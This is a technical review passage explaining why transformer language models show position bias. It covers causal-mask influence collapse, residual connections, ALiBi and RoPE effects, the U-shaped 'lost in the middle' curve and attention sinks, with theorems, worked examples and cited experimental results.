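This is attention rollout without the residual term, and $P^{(t)}_{ij}$ is the cumulative influence of token $j$ on position $i$. Their Theorem 4.1 states that, for every position $i$ under a causal mask,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} P^{(t)}_{i1} = 1, \qquad P^{(t)}_{ij} \le C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\bigr)^t \quad \text{for } 1<j\le i .$$

As layers are added, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100% at every position, and every other token's share shrinks at least exponentially. The constants $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are between 0 and 1, and $N\varepsilon<1$ for a sequence of $N$ tokens.

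The theorem makes two assumptions about the learned matrices:

- The query and key matrices stay below a fixed size in every layer.
- The product of the value matrices also stays bounded, however many layers it covers, so that representations can't grow without limit.

It also describes a stripped-down network. There is one attention head per layer, and there are no residual connections, feed-forward networks or positional encodings.

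The two assumptions keep attention scores within a fixed range, so softmax gives every visible token a weight of at least some $\varepsilon$ above zero. The proof depends on this minimum. Suppose we trace influence backwards from position $i$, choosing one position in each layer with probabilities equal to the attention weights. $P^{(t)}_{ij}$ is the probability that the trace ends at token $j$. The mask only lets the trace stay where it is or move towards the start, so it can't return to $j$ after moving past it. Each of the $j-1$ tokens before $j$ has a weight of at least $\varepsilon$, so in every layer at least a fraction $(j-1)\varepsilon$ of the remaining probability moves past $j$. Only the first token has nothing before it, so all the probability ends up there as layers are added.

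Softmax can make this leak tiny but can't stop it, because it gives every visible token some weight. An attention rule that allowed exact zeros could stop it, since a late token that gave all its weight to itself in every layer would keep its own content. Wu and colleagues connect this to earlier reports that replacing softmax with ReLU, which can output zero, weakens attention sinks.

The theorem provides little information about the speed of convergence in a network of realistic depth. In a context of 1,000 tokens, $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.001, so the bound on the second token's influence falls by less than 0.1% per layer and is still about 0.9 after 100 layers. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, even the bound on the 500th token falls by only 0.05% per layer. Real convergence can be much faster than the bound. In the four-token example, the second token's share eventually halves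 with each layer, while the bound guarantees a fall of only about a quarter per layer.

Herasimchyk and colleagues proved that under a causal mask, each additional layer raises the total influence of all tokens before any given cutoff in the context or leaves it unchanged, even with residual connections. This holds if later tokens place no more of their attention before the cutoff than earlier tokens do. The averaged attention patterns they took from trained models nearly satisfied this condition, with violations in about 0.42% of comparisons for models with RoPE and at most one in a million for models with ALiBi. The push towards the start therefore doesn't require infinitely many layers, although other parts of the network can offset it.

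### Sliding windows and prefixes

Some models limit each token to a window of recent tokens, which reduces the cost of long inputs. The first token is then invisible to most of the context in any one layer, but its content can still move forward in steps. With a window of $w$ tokens, content travels at most $w-1$ positions per layer. It needs

$$m = \left\lceil \frac{N-1}{w-1} \right\rceil$$

layers to get from the first position to the last, or ten layers for 10,001 tokens and a window of 1,001. Theorem 4.2 of Wu and colleagues shows that influence still converges on the first token, with a slower guaranteed rate:

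$$P^{(t)}_{ij} \le C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon^{m}\bigr)^{t/(2m)} .$$

Narrowing the window in the four-token example to two tokens shows the delay. The first token has no influence on the last position after two layers. After three, it has 12.5%, compared with 72% under the full mask, and tokens 2 and 3 have the most influence, with 37.5% each. After six layers, the first token has 66%, compared with 96%. A small window can therefore keep influence from peaking near the start in a model with few layers, even though the limit as layers are added is the same as under the full mask.

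A prefix mask changes the limit. It lets the first $K$ tokens all attend to one another, while each later token attends to the prefix and the tokens between the prefix and itself. Influence that reaches the prefix can circulate inside it but can't leave, so influence converges on the $K$ prefix tokens as a group, and each of them keeps a share above some fixed minimum (Theorem 4.3).

Wu and colleagues describe all three cases with a term from graph theory, the centre node. If an arrow runs from each token to every token that may attend to it, a centre node is a token from which arrows lead, directly or in several steps, to every other token. The first token is the only centre node under a causal or sliding-window mask, and all $K$ prefix tokens are centre nodes under a prefix mask. Only whether a token can reach all the others matters, because softmax gives every permitted connection a positive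 weight.

### A test with identical items

Wu and colleagues tested whether the bias affects answers by training small attention networks on a retrieval task. Each input had eight items, each followed by its label, and ended with a query item. The network had to give the label of the item that matched the query. During training, the match was equally likely to be in any of the eight positions, so the data did not favour any position. The test items came from new classes, so the networks had to read the labels from the context instead of recalling them.

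The table shows the results of the test with identical items at two positions. Each figure is the accuracy with the correct label at the earlier position minus the accuracy with it at the later one, in percentage points, averaged over five training runs. "Middle" is the fourth pair and "last" is the eighth. The networks had no positional encoding.

| Network | First vs middle | First vs last | Middle vs last |
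|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, no residual connections | 5.9 | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| 4 layers, no residual connections | 7.7 | 9.4 | 2.1 |
| 6 layers, no residual connections | 9.1 | 10.6 | 1.1 |
| 2 layers, residual connections | 24.7 | 26.6 | −0.4 |
| 6 layers, residual connections | 10.7 | 13.8 | −0.2 |
| 10 layers, residual connections | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

The networks without residual connections favour the first pair, and this preference grows with depth, which is the direction the theory predicts. They show little preference between the middle and last pairs. With positional encodings that favour nearby tokens, the preference for the first pair starts lower but also grows with depth.

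The gaps are small compared with what uniform attention would suggest. In a two-layer network with uniform attention and this input of 17 tokens, the first item would have about 18 times as much influence on the last position as the eighth item. The trained two-layer network favoured the first pair by only 7.7 points. It had learned to attend by content, which counteracts most of the mask's bias toward early tokens. If influence had collapsed onto the first token, the network could not have done the task.

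With residual connections, which nearly every real transformer has, the bias was strongest in the shallowest network and almost gone at ten layers. One would expect the opposite from the attention-only theorem. But the bias did not shrink with depth in a second version of the task, where the items shared a common component and were harder to tell apart. In that version, the first-versus-last gap in networks with residual connections rose from 5.3 points at two layers to 9.2 at six and 12.0 at ten. The experiment therefore supports a built-in preference for the start, but the effect of depth in a realistic network depends on the task.

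In *Sparse attention 7*, Ziming Liu found a different pattern in a smaller experiment. He trained networks without positional encodings to output the token at a fixed position in a sequence of ten random tokens. A one-layer network could return only the last token. With two or three layers, the first and last tokens were easy to retrieve and those in the middle were hard, which Liu suggests is a simple mechanism for "lost in the middle". But the network has to find the token by its position, and only the mask provides information about position. A middle token may be hard to retrieve because the network can't identify its position, even if the token's content reaches the end of the sequence. The pattern also broke up into irregular spikes when Liu added residual connections and feed-forward networks.

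### Trained models do not collapse

Complete convergence on the first token would make a language model useless. Under a causal mask the first token attends only to itself, so its identity alone fixes its state in every layer, as Ruscio and colleagues note. In many models, including Llama and Mistral, the first token is a marker that software adds to every input. If all influence came from that marker, the model would predict the same next token for every prompt.

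Measurements confirm that this does not happen. Herasimchyk and colleagues computed attention-only rollout for ten pretrained models with 28 to 80 layers and compared it with gradient measurements of each token's influence. In the two 36-layer models whose profiles they plot in detail, the rollout assigned nearly all influence to the first token, while measured influence was high at both ends of the context. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average distance between the two profiles was 0.62 out of a possible 1. If a rollout sits entirely on the first token, this distance equals the average position of the measured influence. A distance of 0.62 would then place that average somewhat past the middle of the context, whereas the theorem predicts the very start.

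The attention-only calculation collapses at the models' actual depth, so insufficient depth can't explain the mismatch. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) reports a similar gap. It proves that in an idealised model of causal attention, token representations eventually merge into a single point, but reports that simulations seldom show this.

Wu and colleagues left residual connections, value projections and feed-forward networks to future work. Herasimchyk and colleagues and Chowdhury both describe why real models do not collapse as a problem the theorem leaves open. Both explain it mainly by residual connections, which the theorem omits and which let a late token's content pass through a layer without being averaged with the tokens before it.

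## Why residual connections and positional encodings favour recent tokens

Residual connections favour recent tokens because they preserve part of each position's own content in every layer. The last position starts with the last token's content and only gradually mixes in content from further back. Positional encodings can add to this preference by giving nearby tokens higher attention scores. The causal mask favours early tokens, and when this effect is about as strong as the preference for recent ones, influence can become U-shaped, with the first and last tokens mattering more than those in the middle.

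### Four tokens with residual connections

To include the residual connection in the calculation of cumulative influence, replace each layer's attention matrix $A$ with

$$R = (1-\lambda)\,I + \lambda A .$$

The mixing weight $\lambda$ is the share of a token's new representation that comes from attention, and the rest comes through the residual connection. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the attention-only calculation, in which all influence converges on the first token. Abnar and Zuidema's rollout uses $\lambda = 1/2$.

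Take the four-token context with uniform attention again, now with two layers and $\lambda = 1/2$. Multiplying out gives

$$R^2 = \tfrac14 I + \tfrac12 A + \tfrac14 A^2 .$$

This is like tracing influence backwards from the last position and tossing a coin in each layer to decide whether to stay put or take one attention step. A quarter of the influence stays at token 4. Half takes one step and spreads evenly over the four tokens. The last quarter takes two steps and spreads as it did without residual connections, with 25/48 of that quarter on token 1 and 3/48 on token 4. In total, token 1 has 1/8 + 25/192 = 0.255 of the influence, and token 4 has 1/4 + 1/8 + 3/192 = 0.391. The two middle tokens each have less than token 1 or token 4.

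| Layers | $\lambda$ | Sum of $\lambda$ over layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |
| 6 | 1/2 | 3 | 0.670 | 0.186 | 0.085 | 0.060 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 1 | 0.251 | 0.167 | 0.133 | 0.449 |

With six layers and $\lambda = 1/2$, the U shape disappears because only 1/64 of the influence passes through all six layers without an attention step. The U shape returns when $\lambda$ falls to 1/6. The second and fourth rows have very different depths but similar profiles, because in both the influence passes through one attention step on average. The sum of the mixing weights matters more here than the number of layers.

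### When influence still collapses

*A Residual-Aware Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) proves that this sum also determines whether influence still collapses onto the first token in very deep networks. It does if the sum of $\lambda_t$ over all layers is infinite. If the sum is finite, every token keeps some of its own content however many layers follow. The proof assumes that attention scores stay within a fixed range and that no single layer completely erases a token's own content.

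For example, suppose attention contributes less at each layer, with $\lambda_t = 1/(t+1)^2$ at layer $t$. The share of influence that bypasses attention at every layer is the product of the factors $1-\lambda_t$, which never falls below 1/2. With $\lambda_t = 1/(t+1)$, the sum of the $\lambda_t$ grows without limit and influence collapses, but very slowly: after 100 layers the sum is only 4.2. A real model has a fixed number of layers, so its sum is always finite and the theorem can't be used to predict the shape of its influence curve. The theorem does show that residual connections alone are not enough to prevent collapse. If $\lambda$ is fixed at 1/2, the sum over 36 layers is 18, and most of the influence would end up near the start.

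Herasimchyk and colleagues identify two factors that, at any fixed depth, counter the mask's bias towards the start of the context by shifting influence towards the end. One is a stronger residual connection (a smaller $\lambda$), because the residual path leads only to the token itself, while attention leads to that token or earlier ones. The other is a positional encoding that adds more to the scores of nearer tokens, as ALiBi does. Both results require the regularity condition on averaged attention patterns that trained models nearly satisfy.

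Together with the mask, these tendencies make a U-shaped curve possible but don't guarantee one, so whether a particular model has one has to be measured. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a counterexample with three tokens that meets all the conditions. The second token attends almost entirely to itself, and the third almost entirely to the second. With a total mixing of 2, the influence of the three tokens is about 0.02, 0.84 and 0.14, so the middle token has by far the most.

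### The test on trained models

To compare the theory with real models, one needs the mixing weight of each layer. Herasimchyk and colleagues calculate it from the size of the representations before and after attention:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\|X^{(t)}\| + \|\mathrm{Attn}\| - \|X^{(t-1)}\|}{2\,\|X^{(t)}\|} .$$

$\lambda_t$ is attention's share of the new representation's length, averaged over the two possible orders of adding the old representation and attention's output. If the old representation has length 10 and attention adds a vector of length 2 at right angles to it, the new length is 10.2 and $\lambda_t$ is 0.11.

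The researchers handled attention patterns differently for the two kinds of positional encoding, ALiBi and RoPE. For the five ALiBi models, they set all content scores to zero, leaving only the mask and the distance penalties. They couldn't do this for the five RoPE models, because RoPE rotates the content vectors and has no effect without them. Instead, they averaged the actual contributions of attention over many texts, so the predictions for these models include more of what the models learned.

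The table gives the average distance between predicted and measured influence, on the same 0-to-1 scale as before. The first column covers ten models on three text collections, and the second covers the same models on Wikipedia.

| Mixing weights | 256 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Fixed ($\lambda = 1/2$) | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Measured in each layer | 0.09 | 0.10 |

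In the main test, the measured weights gave the best prediction in all 30 combinations of model and text collection. That test used inputs of only 256 tokens, less than a tenth of the length of the 20-passage inputs in *Lost in the Middle*. At 2,048 tokens, the advantage over fixed weights was large for the deeper models but almost disappeared for two smaller ALiBi models. For BLOOM-7B, the distance was 0.14 with measured weights and 0.15 with fixed weights.

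The average of 0.09 is a large improvement, but it doesn't by itself show that the predicted curves have the right shape, because a profile with 20% of the influence on the first token, 20% on the last and the rest spread evenly is only 0.10 away from a flat one. The evidence for the U shape comes from the plotted curves, which are high at both ends in many of the models. The result also depends on how one measures $\lambda$. A simpler formula, which divides the length of the attention update by the combined length of both parts, raises the average distance on one text collection from 0.10 to 0.24. For Qwen2.5-72B, the distance rises from 0.12 to 0.48. In the example with lengths 10 and 2, this formula gives 0.17 instead of 0.11, and such differences add up over 80 layers.

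An intervention provides stronger evidence that mixing affects influence. Herasimchyk and colleagues multiplied the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models and predicted how the influence of the first 26 and last 26 tokens would change. All 24 predictions had the right direction, although in four cases the measured change was too small to distinguish from zero. The predicted sizes were much less accurate. In BLOOM-7B, they predicted that weaker attention would raise the share of the last 26 tokens by 8.4 percentage points, but it rose by 2.3. The predictions keep the attention patterns fixed, while in the real model changing one layer also changes attention in later layers.

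*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) reports that recency bias grows steadily from layer to layer, while primacy bias is slight and diminishes. This seems to contradict the theory, which predicts that the mask has the opposite effect as layers are added. But the two results may concern different quantities. The study looked at single layers, and a representation in a late layer has few layers left in which to reach the last position, so representations near the end matter most there. The theory concerns cumulative influence, which starts from the input tokens, and these have all the layers ahead of them. The bias profiles hardly changed when the researchers scrambled the words, as one would expect if the bias comes largely from the model's structure. The content of the text still made some difference, with function words such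 as "the" showing more recency and content words more primacy.

### Untrained networks

Chowdhury argues that the U-shape is present before a model has learned anything. With random weights, attention is roughly uniform, and adding residual connections to the formula for deep causal averaging gives

$$\rho_T(x) = (1-\lambda)^T\,\delta(1-x) + \sum_{r=1}^{T} \binom{T}{r}\lambda^r(1-\lambda)^{T-r}\,\frac{1}{(r-1)!}\left(\ln\frac1x\right)^{r-1}.$$

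As before, $x$ is the position as a fraction of the context and $T$ is the number of layers; $r$ is the number of attention steps. The first term is the influence that takes no attention steps, and $\delta$ places all of it on the last token. The sum is the influence that takes at least one attention step, and it never increases from the start of the context to the end.

The right arm of this U is therefore a spike one token wide. With 24 layers and $\lambda = 1/24$, the last token has 36% of the influence and the first tenth of the context has 15%. The last tenth, excluding the final token, has just under 4%, which is less than an even share. Such a curve could explain why a model attends to the word it has just read, but not why it makes better use of a whole passage near the end. The size of the spike also depends heavily on the mixing weight $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1/2$, the path that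 skips attention in all 24 layers carries only one part in 17 million of the influence.

To test the formula, Chowdhury measured gradients in a 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights, using 2,048 input tokens. The gradients were large at the start of the input, small in the middle and large again at the last token, with a peak about 100 times as high as the lowest point. The rank correlation between the measured and theoretical curves was 0.99. The correlation between the curves measured with and without RoPE was also 0.99. Two untrained GPT-2 networks, with 12 and 24 layers, produced similar curves, although GPT-2 encodes positions by adding a vector to each token instead of rotating queries and keys.

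These correlations are mainly evidence of the long descent from the start. The plotted curves are better evidence for the spike, because it is one of 2,048 positions, and moving one position from the highest rank to the lowest would reduce a perfect correlation by only 0.003.

Chowdhury argues that Herasimchyk and colleagues' theory is partly circular. They attribute the U-shaped curve to the architecture but take their mixing weights from trained models. If training sets those weights, the curve may also reflect training.

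The criticism is fair about the origin of the bias, especially for the RoPE models, whose attention patterns also come from training. But it doesn't undermine the theory as a prediction of influence in trained models, because Herasimchyk and colleagues calculated the weights from the forward pass alone, without fitting them to the influence curves they wanted to predict. They also predicted in advance which direction changes would take under intervention. The results about the direction of each tendency don't depend on measured weights. Chowdhury's formula has a fitted mixing weight, even though it describes an untrained network.

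Chowdhury's theory shows that a causal mask and residual connections are enough to give tokens at both ends of the context high influence before training. But Herasimchyk and colleagues point out that its formula is a special case of theirs, with uniform attention and the same mixing weight in every layer. It produces a single spike instead of the broad rise towards the end that they measured in trained models. Something else must therefore broaden the spike, and a preference for nearby tokens within each layer would do so.

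### Distance penalties and the causal mask

ALiBi produces such a preference directly. In a single layer, its penalty of $m$ per token of distance makes attention fall exponentially. Wu and colleagues studied what happens over several layers without residual connections. For two tokens that are $d$ positions apart, with layers counted from 0 to $t$, their Theorem 4.5 gives

$$P^{(t)}_{ij} = \Theta\!\left(\binom{t+d}{d}\,e^{-md}\right), \qquad d = i-j .$$

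The binomial coefficient is the number of paths between the two tokens, which grows with distance. The exponential is the penalty accumulated along a path, which is the same for every path because the steps must add up to $d$. Near the end of the context the number of paths grows faster than the penalty, and further back the penalty takes over. The product peaks at a distance of about

$$d^* = \frac{t}{e^m-1} .$$

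With $t = 24$ and $m = 1/2$, the steepest slope in an eight-head ALiBi model, the peak is 37 tokens back. Doubling $t$ moves it to 74 tokens back, while raising $m$ to 1 moves it to 14. With the gentlest slope, 1/256, the peak would be about 6,100 tokens back, so in a shorter context influence would keep rising back to the first token. Real models mix heads with different slopes, and $\Theta$ allows for constant factors that depend on the content, so the formula is a guide to how the peak moves but can't locate it exactly.

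In the four-token example, suppose each token of distance halves a token's exponential, so that $m = \ln 2$, or about 0.69. After two layers without residual connections, the influences are 0.18, 0.24, 0.29 and 0.28. Token 3 has slightly more influence than token 4, as the formula predicts with $t = 1$, so the curve has a single peak before the end rather than a U shape. Adding residual connections with $\lambda = 1/2$ gives 0.08, 0.13, 0.21 and 0.59, which rises all the way to the end. Token 3 now has more influence than token 2, unlike in the example with uniform attention, because the penalty extends the last token's advantage to its neighbour. But the penalty is so steep for this short context that it also removes the first token's advantage.

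Influence can be high at the start and also rise broadly at the end only if the distance penalty favours nearby tokens without cutting off the earliest ones. ALiBi can meet both requirements because its slopes vary across heads. Heads with steep slopes favour the end, while those with gentle slopes attend almost evenly.

### Why RoPE's pull is weaker

RoPE has no explicit penalty, but it can also reduce attention to distant tokens. Suppose that a query and a key point in nearly the same direction before rotation. The further apart the tokens are, the more RoPE turns the two vectors away from each other, and the lower their score becomes. Wu and colleagues analysed the slowest-turning pair of numbers, with angle $\theta$ per token, and found in Theorem 4.7 that

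$$P^{(t)}_{ij} = \Theta\!\left(\binom{t+d}{d}\,e^{-c\,d^2\theta^2}\right)$$

for some positive constant $c$. As with ALiBi, more layers move the peak towards the start, and a stronger positional effect (here a larger $\theta$) moves it towards the end.

The effect is weak because $\theta$ is only about 1/10,000. At a distance of 1,000 tokens, the slowest pair has turned by 0.1 radians, which lowers the score of two perfectly aligned vectors by 0.5%. ALiBi's gentlest slope subtracts 3.9 from the score at the same distance, which divides the exponentiated score by about 50. The theorem requires the rotation over the whole context to stay below half a circle, which limits the context to about 31,000 tokens at this speed. Beyond that, the two vectors begin to turn back towards each other.

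This is compatible with Chowdhury's finding that RoPE makes no difference in an untrained network, because Wu and colleagues assume that queries and keys are already nearly aligned. In an untrained network, they point in random directions. Rotating a random vector gives another random vector with the same distribution, so the expected scores don't depend on distance. RoPE can favour nearby tokens only after training has aligned queries and keys enough for its rotations to reduce their scores.

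The same argument doesn't apply to ALiBi, whose penalty doesn't depend on content. In an untrained head with a slope of 1/2, a token in a long context would give about 39% of its attention to itself. Chowdhury's result therefore shows that a recency effect can occur without a positional encoding, but not that all encodings are irrelevant before training.

The difference between ALiBi and RoPE grows with context length. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (Lian, 2026) proves that ALiBi keeps attention to distant tokens below a fixed bound, however long the context becomes. For example, with equal content scores and a slope of 1/256, the last 1,000 tokens always receive at least 98% of a head's attention. RoPE can't guarantee this if content scores are bounded, because the share of attention on any fixed number of recent tokens approaches zero as the context grows. A RoPE model may still favour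 recent tokens at the context lengths people use, but the encoding doesn't force it to.

### A proof of the U-shape in a toy model

*Kinetic Theory for Transformers and the Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomenon* (Duerinckx, Geshkovski and Rossi) proves that distance decay and causal masking together can produce a U-shaped retrieval curve with a single lowest point. In the paper's model, each token is a point on a circle, and time $t$ stands in for depth. Earlier points influence how each point moves, with an ALiBi-like weight that decays at rate $\kappa$ over the length of the context. The retrieval score measures how close the last point ends up to the starting position of a chosen source token.

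For random prompts, the score is U-shaped in the position of the source if $\kappa$ is positive and

$$t\,a_{\max} \le \min\{\,3-\sqrt3,\; 2(1-e^{-\kappa})\,\},$$

where $a_{\max}$ measures how strongly the points interact. The condition limits depth, because in a network that is too deep for its decay rate the pull towards the start could overwhelm the rise at the end. As $\kappa$ approaches zero, the permitted depth does too. Without any decay, the formula for the score falls all the way from start to end, just as the continuous part of Chowdhury's curve does. Both calculations therefore suggest that a right arm more than one token wide requires a preference for nearby tokens in addition to the mask and residual connections.

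The toy model leaves out much of a real transformer, including its learned matrices, and the proof doesn't cover RoPE. The effect of position is also very small, and inversely proportional to the number of tokens, because any one random token has little effect on where the last one ends up. With eight possible token values and 1,000 tokens, a difference of one unit between two points on the theoretical curve changes the score by 0.0003, compared with a baseline of about 0.16. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22-point drop must involve more than this mechanism.

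Layer normalisation, which rescales each token's representation to a standard size, may be another source of recency bias, as Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders*. Averaging could be one cause. The mean of 100 independent vectors of length 1 has a length of about 0.1, so after uniform attention, later positions hold shorter vectors than the first because they average more tokens. Normalisation restores their length, which gives more weight to the only positions that can contain late tokens. Residual connections should make the effect smaller, since each position also keeps its own token at full length.

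Herasimchyk and colleagues don't include a separate term for normalisation, which they consider unnecessary because their predictions for ALiBi models fit well without it. But they measured their mixing weights in networks that use normalisation, so the weights may already include part of its effect. The good fit therefore doesn't show how much of the recency comes from residual connections alone.

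### Influence and accuracy

All of these theories predict cumulative influence, but none predicts how accurately a trained language model will answer a question. Chowdhury says that the gradient curves do not directly measure retrieval accuracy. Even the retrieval score of Duerinckx and colleagues measures only whether the last token has moved towards the source, and their test includes no question that makes the source relevant.

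The small networks that Wu and colleagues trained on retrieval show how far influence and accuracy can diverge. The table extends the first-versus-last gaps, again in percentage points, from their test with identical items to networks with positional encodings. A negative gap means the network favours the last item.

| Positional encoding | 2 layers, no residual | 2 layers, residual | 6 layers, no residual | 6 layers, residual |
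|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 26.6 | 10.6 | 13.8 |
| ALiBi-type penalty | −7.3 | −16.4 | 1.4 | 8.7 |
| RoPE | −0.2 | 39.4 | 4.4 | 43.6 |

The networks without residual connections behaved as the theory predicts. Both encodings reduced the preference for the first item, the ALiBi-type penalty more than RoPE, and extra layers moved the preference back towards the start. The theory also predicts that residual connections move it towards the end, but in five of the six comparisons they moved it towards the start. With RoPE and two layers, adding them made a network with almost no preference favour the first item by 39 points.

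This doesn't refute the theorem about residual connections, which compares networks with the same attention patterns. A network trained with residual connections can learn different patterns, and these evidently affected accuracy more than the residual path did directly. The experiment also doesn't show that residual connections cause primacy in large language models, since its networks had one attention head per layer and only eight items to search.

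Nearly all large models combine a causal mask with residual connections, yet the gap in accuracy between their best and worst positions varies widely, which also suggests that these features alone don't determine accuracy. A full explanation would have to cover when learned attention finds the evidence despite its position. A head that gives 90% of its attention to the right passage can bring that passage's content to the last position in a single step, even if the passage lies where average influence is lowest.

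## Why the first token attracts so much attention

In most trained language models, many attention heads give the largest share of their weight to the first token, whatever that token is. The main reason is that softmax weights must sum to one, so a head has to place its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first token suits this purpose because models learn to give it a value vector that adds very little to the head's output. Its large weight is therefore poor evidence that a model makes good use of the start of its input.

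### The failure of streaming models

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, 2023) came across the attention sink while trying to run language models on endless text, such as a day-long conversation. A model normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache, which grows with every token. The obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent ones. The researchers tried this with Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss. A perplexity of 5 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among five equally likely tokens.

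| Tokens kept in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1,024 most recent | 5,158 |
| First 4 and 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

Models predicted text far worse once the first tokens left the cache. Replacing those tokens with four line breaks worked almost as well as keeping them, so their content hardly mattered. The damage varied between models, and Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only from 12.1 to 17.9.

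The softmax formula explains the collapse. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.80 and two recent tokens weights of 0.15 and 0.05. If the first token's value vector has length 0.1 and the other two have length 2, the three tokens contribute vectors of length 0.08, 0.30 and 0.10. Removing the first token removes its exponential from the softmax denominator, so the other two weights grow fivefold, to 0.75 and 0.25. The head now adds vectors of length 1.5 and 0.5, far larger than those the later layers received in training.

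Xiao and colleagues ran several models stably over 4 million tokens by keeping the first four tokens in the cache. The models still could not use anything that had left the cache, so this did not extend their memory.

Sinks are very common. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. In 64-token inputs, 99% of the heads in Llama-3-8B and 97% of those in Mistral-7B met this criterion. With random tokens as input, 91% of the heads in Llama-3-8B and 75% of those in Mistral-7B still met it.

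### Weights that must sum to one

Xiao and colleagues attributed the sink to softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when its query matches nothing well. Gu and colleagues tested this explanation by training Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters. In one version, they gave each head an extra learnable key with a value vector fixed at zero, so weight on this key affected the output only by reducing the weight left for real tokens. In the ordinary model, 18% of heads had a sink on the first token. With the extra key, none did, and 73% had a sink on the extra key. The prediction loss was almost the same in both models.

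When the extra key had a fixed value vector of length 20 instead of zero, the sink moved back to the first token. Only 1.5% of heads had a sink on the extra key, while 26% had one on the first token. Sinks therefore seem to form where attention weight has little effect on a head's output.

Gu and colleagues also replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 without dividing by a shared total. The share of heads with a sink fell from 18% to 0.4%. When they divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, the share rose to 30%. In models with a billion parameters, removing the division by a shared total reduced the share from 45% to 2.5%, while the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. These comparisons are strong evidence that dividing by a shared total is a cause of sinks.

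### A task that requires a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that for one kind of task, softmax attention can't do without a sink. Each input begins with a marker token and contains one trigger token at a random position $j$. The model must output the average of the tokens from the second to the trigger when it reaches the trigger, and zero everywhere else:

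$$y^{(i)} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{j-1}\displaystyle\sum_{k=2}^{j} x^{(k)} & \text{if } i=j,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The task imitates heads in real models. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to the marker at the start of the input, which has the shortest value vector.

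The theorem for a single layer concerns models whose worst-case error on the task is close to zero. For any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, if the error is small enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\alpha_{i1} \ge 1-\varepsilon \quad \text{at every position } i \ne j .$$

In other words, nearly all the weight must be on the marker whenever the current token is not the trigger.

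The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at some position other than the trigger, an ordinary token keeps a weight of at least 10%, however small the error becomes. The output there must be almost zero, so that token's value vector must be almost zero too. But at the trigger, the model uses the same value vectors to compute the average. If two tokens both have value vectors near zero, the model can't produce the different averages they require. The marker doesn't cause this conflict because its content is never part of the average.

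ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one, can solve the task without a sink. Ran-Milo divides each weight by the number of tokens after the marker. If the trigger's query gives each of those tokens a score of 1, the output is their exact average. The output for every other query is zero if all its scores are zero or below. Consistent with this, small trained networks formed strong sinks with softmax but none with ReLU.

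The result for several layers is weaker because it guarantees a sink only in at least one layer, at one or more positions other than the trigger. The proof also uses networks that consist of attention alone, without feed-forward networks. The theorem explains why a head that is useful only occasionally needs a sink, but it doesn't establish how many heads in a language model are like this.

An experiment with the training objective also supports this explanation. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained the same eight-layer network in two ways. When it had to predict every token, the first token received 31.6% of the attention. When only the answer to a final question counted, so that most outputs no longer had to be harmless, the first token received 4.9%. Part of this difference could be because the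 second version received much less feedback in training, since Gu and colleagues found that sinks appear only after enough effective training.

### Limiting how far information spreads

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also protect a deep model from over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes the representations of different tokens too similar. A head that attends to the sink adds very little, so each token's representation passes through that layer nearly unchanged. They support the argument with a bound on how strongly a change in token $i$ at the input can affect token $j$ after $L$ layers:

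$$\left\| \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)} .$$

Each $\bar\alpha$ is the total weight of one step across all heads, including a term for the residual connection, and $C$ limits how much a layer can amplify a change. More layers and longer contexts add paths, so the researchers expected larger models and models trained on longer texts to have stronger sinks.

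They tested this in three ways:

- In Gemma 7B, they changed a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on other tokens. The change spread much further when they removed the marker from the start of the input.
- They counted the heads in Llama 3.1 that gave the marker more than 80% of their attention on average. These made up 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model.
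- They trained models with about 120 million parameters on sequences of different lengths. Sinks were almost absent with 128-token sequences and much more common with longer ones.

The training experiment is the most convincing, because every model processed the same total number of tokens and reached a similar loss. Removing the marker from a trained model is harder to interpret, because it disrupts much more than mixing. In a small model that Barbero and colleagues had trained with the marker always first, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The Llama comparison is also harder to interpret, because the models differ in more than depth. Gu and colleagues, who used a lower threshold, found that sinks grew with model size in only one of five model families.

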